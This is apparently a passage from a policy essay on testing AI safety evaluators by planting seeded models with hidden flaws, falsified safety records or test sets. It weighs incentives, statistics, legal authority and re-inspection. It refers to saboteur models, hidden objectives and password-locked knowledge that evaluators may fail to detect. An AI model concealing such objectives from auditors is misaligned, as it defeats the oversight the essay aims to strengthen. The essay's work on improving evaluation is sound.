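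Bova and colleagues accept that governments would need to monitor AI companies independently, and they recommend tracking regulators' detection rates. The lower the detection rate, the harsher the penalties must be to deter companies. In their model, a rate of around 60% worked best, because a lower rate deterred too few companies and a much higher one stopped companies from taking risks that society would have accepted.

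They admit that nobody knows in advance what detection rate a regulatory market would achieve, but suggest that the government or an independent observer could estimate it, for example from the reliability of existing AI audits. Measuring that reliability requires knowing what the audits missed. Planted cases avoid this problem because the tester knows about each one and can tell when an evaluator misses it.

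### How planted cases would change the incentives

Planted cases could also make the bounty work even when every company is behaving well, by giving careful regulators something to catch. Bova and colleagues did not model this, but the effect is easy to calculate from their figures.

Suppose the government plants a violation in one of every ten engagements and all real companies are safe. A careful regulator catches 60% of the plants, or 0.06 per engagement, and a careless one catches none. Being careful costs 1 unit per engagement, so it pays only if the bounty is more than 1 ÷ 0.06, or about 16.7 units per catch. More generally:

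Minimum bounty = extra cost of being careful ÷ (share of engagements planted × difference in detection rates)

If the careless regulator caught 30% of the planted models instead of none, the minimum would double to about 33. If the government planted one engagement in six, the minimum in the original example would fall to 10.

The bounty of 16.7 is much larger than the vigilant payment of 1.2, but the government would rarely pay it. A careful regulator would collect it in about six engagements out of 100, so it would cost the government an average of 1 unit per engagement, plus the cost of making the plants.

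The bigger problem is false alarms. If the bounty is 20 units, a careful regulator makes an average profit of 0.2 per engagement, but one that flags every model without examining any makes 2. Bova and colleagues warn that bounties could tempt regulators to fake or exaggerate violations. The government could fine regulators for flagging sound models. In this example, a fine of more than 2 units per false alarm would be enough, assuming the careful regulator never raises one. But the government would need to know which models were sound, so it would have to plant clean controls too.

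Planted cases would also strengthen the vigilant scheme. When all companies are safe, a planted violation is the only violation a careless regulator can miss. But the regulator would again have to lose more than 16.7 units for missing one, or about 14 ordinary payments of 1.2, so taking back the fee for that one job would not be enough.

Cash bounties may not be legal everywhere. Under SB 813, an IVO may not accept terms that make its payment depend on the results of its assessment. Kalkar and colleagues likewise oppose paying evaluators more for finding more failures. They would let the quality of an evaluator's past work influence its new assignments, and a government could use detection rates from planted cases to help judge that quality.

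Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system can in effect become a bounty if it rewards regulators for reporting violations. Planted cases would reduce this problem, because every evaluator would receive some, however well its clients behaved.

### Four ways to plant a flaw

A government could test evaluators in four ways, each with a different weakness. It could invent an AI company, ask a real one to hand over a model with planted flaws, plant false records in an audit, or give all evaluators an announced set of test models.

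| | Secrecy | Realism | Cost | Who could tip off the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fictitious developer** | Good for a small firm, very poor for a frontier developer | Depends on the size of the firm | High, because the firm needs staff, users and records | Government staff, hired actors, suppliers |
| **Real developer with a seeded model** | Moderate | High | Moderate, mostly the developer's time | The developer's managers and engineers |
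| **False logs or safety documents** | Moderate | High for compliance audits | Low | The developer's compliance staff |
| **Announced test set** | None, except for the answers | Low to moderate | High at first, low per evaluator | Anyone who has seen the answers |

A test using a *fictitious developer* is closest to GAO's tests of ethics boards and Energy Star. It could work if the developer posed as a small company that builds a product on someone else's model. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of an AI tutor for schools, which an evaluator with expertise in education should assess. A government could build such a tutor on a freely available model and train it to do something harmful, such as praising wrong answers from struggling pupils.

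But a good evaluator asks for more than the product. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to see operating logs, complaints and evidence of how people use the system, and to interview staff. The government would have to invent all of this, and an evaluator that phoned one of the schools might expose the test without examining the tutor. GAO would probably count that as a success for the overseer, but the government would learn little about whether the evaluator can find a flaw in an AI system.

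A real developer can provide its own staff, records and offices, so only the flaw has to be fake. Developers also have the skills to make one, as Anthropic showed with its saboteur models. The government should choose the flaw and confirm that it works, because the developer has a stake in the result. The developer might warn an evaluator it likes for being lenient, or make the flaw almost impossible to find if it dislikes the evaluator for being strict.

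The evaluator may also have tested an earlier version of the same model. If the seeded version differs from it in ways that ordinary development wouldn't explain, the evaluator may realise it is being tested before it finds the flaw. A planted flaw in a new, unreleased model would be harder to recognise, but it would need replacing often, since the leading companies release a new model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

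*False records* take the least work to plant and suit compliance audits like those in Illinois. Suppose a developer's safety framework promises a test for dangerous biological knowledge before every release. The developer could give its auditor records in which one release has no such test, or in which the test is dated after the release. An auditor who compares the records with the promise should notice the fault, and there is little room to argue about whether it was there.

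Planting false records tests whether an auditor reads carefully and cross-checks what the company provides, but not whether the auditor could find a hidden objective in a model. False records can also contradict real ones. If an auditor asks an engineer about a test missing from the records and hears that it took place, the auditor might reasonably conclude that somebody misfiled a document.

An *announced test set* gives every evaluator the same models, as NIST did for the detection software in TrojAI, so differences between evaluators' scores can't come from differences between their cases. It can include plenty of clean controls and requires no deception. But like any open test, it may not show much about how evaluators treat a paying client when they are busy.

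These methods would work better together. An announced set could test whether evaluators have the skill to find difficult flaws, and false records could cheaply test whether they do their ordinary work diligently. The government could then save seeded models from real developers, which are harder to arrange, for the flaws that worry it most.

### Why nobody could invent a frontier developer

A fictitious competitor is even less plausible now that the largest AI companies are letting outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this in September 2026, according to Kalkar and colleagues. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our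 first phase of embedded assessments*.

To fool evaluators with that kind of access, a government would need an office full of engineers, months of internal messages, and the records of a very large training run. In Illinois it would also have to explain why nobody had heard of an AI company with more than $500 million in revenue. Kalkar and colleagues note that evaluators and developers' staff often belong to the same professional and social circles, so an evaluator could ask a friend who worked there.

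Embedded evaluators also make it harder to plant a flaw at a real developer. They may know the team that would build the seeded model or have watched the real model's development. A record falsified to show that a safety test was skipped won't fool an evaluator who was on site when the test was run. The developer would have to limit work on the seeded model to a few people whom the evaluators rarely meet.

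Developers make flawed models for research, so one on a company's servers is not suspicious in itself. The risk is that an embedded evaluator finds the seeded model early and correctly assumes someone made it on purpose.

### One year with five evaluators

Suppose a state licenses five evaluators and each carries out 12 engagements a year, two of which are planted. Ten of the 60 engagements are then planted, or one in six.

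Two results a year provide very little information about one evaluator. An evaluator that catches only half of all violations has a 25% chance of catching both planted violations, and one that catches 90% has a 19% chance of missing at least one. Showing a detection rate above 90% requires 29 catches in a row, which would take over 14 years at two a year. By then the evaluator would probably have different staff and methods, so the early results would no longer apply to it.

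The state could collect results faster, but each way of doing so changes what the results measure.

| Design | Results per year | Years to reach the equivalent of 29 | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two plants per evaluator, one flaw each** | 2 per evaluator | 14.5 | One evaluator |
| **The same plants, pooled** | 10 in total | 2.9 | All five evaluators together |
| **Two plants per evaluator, five flaws each** | 10 per evaluator, worth about 5.6 | 5.2 | One evaluator, on models with many flaws |
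| **Five states with the same programme** | 10 per evaluator | 2.9 | One evaluator across all five states |
| **Tests of the evaluator's software** | Dozens or more | Less than 1 | The software |

The legislature could use the pooled results of all five evaluators to judge whether the licensing system works, but not to decide whose licence to revoke. If four evaluators caught every flawed model and the fifth caught none, the pooled rate would be 80%, which might look acceptable. With only ten planted models, the 95% confidence interval around that rate would run from 44% to 97%.

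*Several flaws in one model* give more results for each engagement, but the results are not independent, as with several errors in one paper. If results for flaws in the same model have a correlation of 0.2, ten flaws in two models are equivalent to about 5.6 independent ones, and reaching the equivalent of 29 would take a little over five years. The test would also be less realistic. An evaluator that has found three serious flaws may reject the model and stop looking, as journal reviewers do, or may realise that no real developer would submit such a bad model.

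*Sharing results between governments* seems more promising. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to hold licences in many jurisdictions. If the same five evaluators each carried out 12 engagements a year in each of five states, and every state planted flawed models in two of each evaluator's 12, each evaluator would face ten plants a year and the planted share of its work would not increase. The states would have to agree on what to plant and how to score it, and more officials would know about the plants.

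Automated auditors would allow the largest increase in the number of tests. If an evaluator relies on an AI agent to search for flaws, the government could test that agent in a sealed environment on dozens of seeded models, a set about the size of AuditBench.

Such a test would measure the agent but not the people who use it. Evaluators may give the agent poor instructions or overlook what it finds, especially if they read only its summary. In Anthropic's experiment, the summary exposed just one of the three saboteurs. The government would still need some planted engagements to test the whole evaluation. If all five evaluators bought the same agent, they would also tend to miss the same flaws, so hiring a second evaluator would add little protection.

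Twelve engagements a year is a high estimate for an evaluator of frontier models. If ten developers were large enough to need an annual audit in Illinois, five evaluators would average two audits each per year. A single plant would then make up a third of an evaluator's engagements. The twice-yearly assessments in the federal FRONTIER AI Act would double the number of real cases to four per evaluator. Covert testing is therefore more practical if evaluators also assess the many companies that use AI in their products, as Kalkar and colleagues want for other reasons.

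The programme so far has not tested for false alarms by giving evaluators models without planted flaws. Adding two of these clean controls per evaluator would make a third of all engagements fake, which is probably too many, but an announced test set could include them instead. Disputes over real evaluations would also help reveal false alarms, because developers have good reason to challenge them, though not missed flaws, which nobody appeals.

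### Authority and consent

Coast IRB accused GAO of crimes even though GAO was acting at the request of Congress. A state agency with no clear power to run covert tests would be in a much weaker position. The legislature could give the agency that power and protect developers that help with the tests. Without that protection, a company would be unwise to give its auditor false safety records in a state that can fine it $3 million.

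The definition of "deploy" in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* excludes giving a frontier model to a third party mainly for evaluation. A developer that gave an evaluator a seeded model would therefore not be deploying it, which seems to reduce one legal obstacle to these tests, although other duties could still apply.

The agency could ask evaluators to consent when they apply for a licence. The terms might allow up to two unannounced test cases a year, within the evaluator's field and at its normal fee. This would avoid the main complaint of the Linux developers, who had never agreed to any test. The condition would also be fairly mild in California, where designation is voluntary. But if evaluators gain little from a licence, a strict condition might deter the weaker ones from applying, and the government would learn nothing about them.

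Evaluators could consent to the programme without spoiling the test, because they would not know which case was planted. California's agency must publish its requirements for IVOs anyway, and it must set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers could advise on what kinds of flaw occur in practice, but they should not see the planted cases.

### Custody and recall

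A seeded model could do harm if it escaped, so the tester should avoid giving it a dangerous ability, even when the evaluator's job is to look for one. For example, to test whether evaluators can find hidden knowledge of biological weapons, the tester could hide knowledge of harmless but equally obscure chemistry behind a password. The evaluator would have to agree in advance to look for hidden knowledge in general. Otherwise, it could fairly say that harmless chemistry was outside its remit.

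A real developer can keep the seeded model on its own computers and let the evaluator use it there. Kalkar and colleagues recommend this kind of controlled environment for sensitive information, with limits on what evaluators can copy or keep. The developer should record which files are flawed so that nobody mistakes them for the real model. It should delete them once any appeal is over.

A wrongful approval could mislead customers, insurers or courts, so the tester also needs a plan for handling one. Companies tried to buy GAO's invented products after being misled by Energy Star's public list. In Connecticut, companies that pass verification can get what Kalkar and colleagues call "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

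The simplest safeguard is for the oversight body to see each evaluation before it takes effect. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body receive the full report and the public get a short statement of the result. The body could withhold the statement for a planted case and tell the evaluator about the test. It might have to act quickly, because the Illinois Act requires a redacted audit report to appear within 30 days, according to a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft.

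### Fees, appeals and publication

An evaluator should receive its ordinary fee for a planted case, because it has done the work and because an unpaid bill would reveal the test. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, and that an independent administrator assign evaluators and pay them from the fund. They designed this to stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, but it would also make it easier to plant cases. Every job and payment would come from the administrator, so a planted case would arrive in the same way as a real one.

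Evaluators also need a way to challenge a result. An evaluator might argue that the planted flaw was too well hidden, that it was outside the agreed scope, or that the evaluator reported a worse flaw that nobody had planted. Kalkar and colleagues want each evaluator to write a plan before starting that states the question, the version of the system and the methods. That plan would settle many arguments about scope. They also want evaluators to be able to report that they had too little evidence for a conclusion. The tester should count such answers separately, because they are neither catches nor misses.

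Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a panel of other designated evaluators judge technical disputes over real evaluations. Such a panel would be awkward for planted cases because its members would learn how the government makes its plants and might be next to receive one. Academics or government scientists would be safer judges.

An evaluator should not lose its licence over a single miss. Even if each of the five evaluators in the worked example caught 90% of planted violations, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them missed one in any given year. A miss could instead lead to extra tests or a closer look at the evaluator's recent work. Coast IRB's closure left hundreds of trials in need of a new board, and a market with only five AI evaluators could not easily lose one.

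Publishing each evaluator's detection rate could help or harm, depending on who chooses the evaluator. In Bova and colleagues' model, a careful regulator deters companies only because they can see that it is careful. But where companies choose their own regulator, they could also use the published rates to find the one that is easiest to fool. This danger is smaller if an administrator assigns evaluators. Until each evaluator has been tested with enough planted models to give a reliable rate, the government could publish the pooled rate for all evaluators every year, with its margin of error.

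### Re-inspecting finished audits

A government could avoid much of this trouble by checking audits that evaluators have already finished. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that the oversight body re-examine a random sample of audits, along with high-stakes cases and any that prompt credible complaints. The US board that oversees financial auditors already reviews their work in a similar way. The oversight body would judge each audit acceptable, in need of specific corrections, or seriously deficient. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to repeat the analysis or do more testing at its own expense.

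Re-inspection has clear advantages over planting. Nobody has to build a flawed model, deceive an evaluator or cancel a false approval. The cases are real, so nobody can dispute whether the flaws are realistic. A reviewer can also see how an evaluator reached its conclusion, and might find that it approved a sound model after skipping half of the tests it had promised to run. A planted violation could not reveal that, because the sound model had no flaw for the evaluator to miss.

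Re-inspection also suits a small market. If Illinois has only ten audits a year, the state could re-inspect all of them without adding any fakes. The auditors would know this in advance, which might make them more careful, as unannounced checks may have done in Gujarat.

As with any repeat inspection, the reviewer may also miss a flaw that the evaluator missed. This risk is serious for AI models because no instrument can show whether a model has a hidden objective. The reviewer also needs access to the version of the model that the evaluator tested, which the developer may have replaced within months.

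Re-inspection is probably better for compliance audits, where most of the evidence is on paper. Planted cases are more valuable for hidden flaws in models, where a second opinion is less reliable. The oversight body could also re-inspect the audits in which an evaluator missed a planted flaw, using the file to determine whether the evaluator never ran the test that would have exposed it or misread the result.
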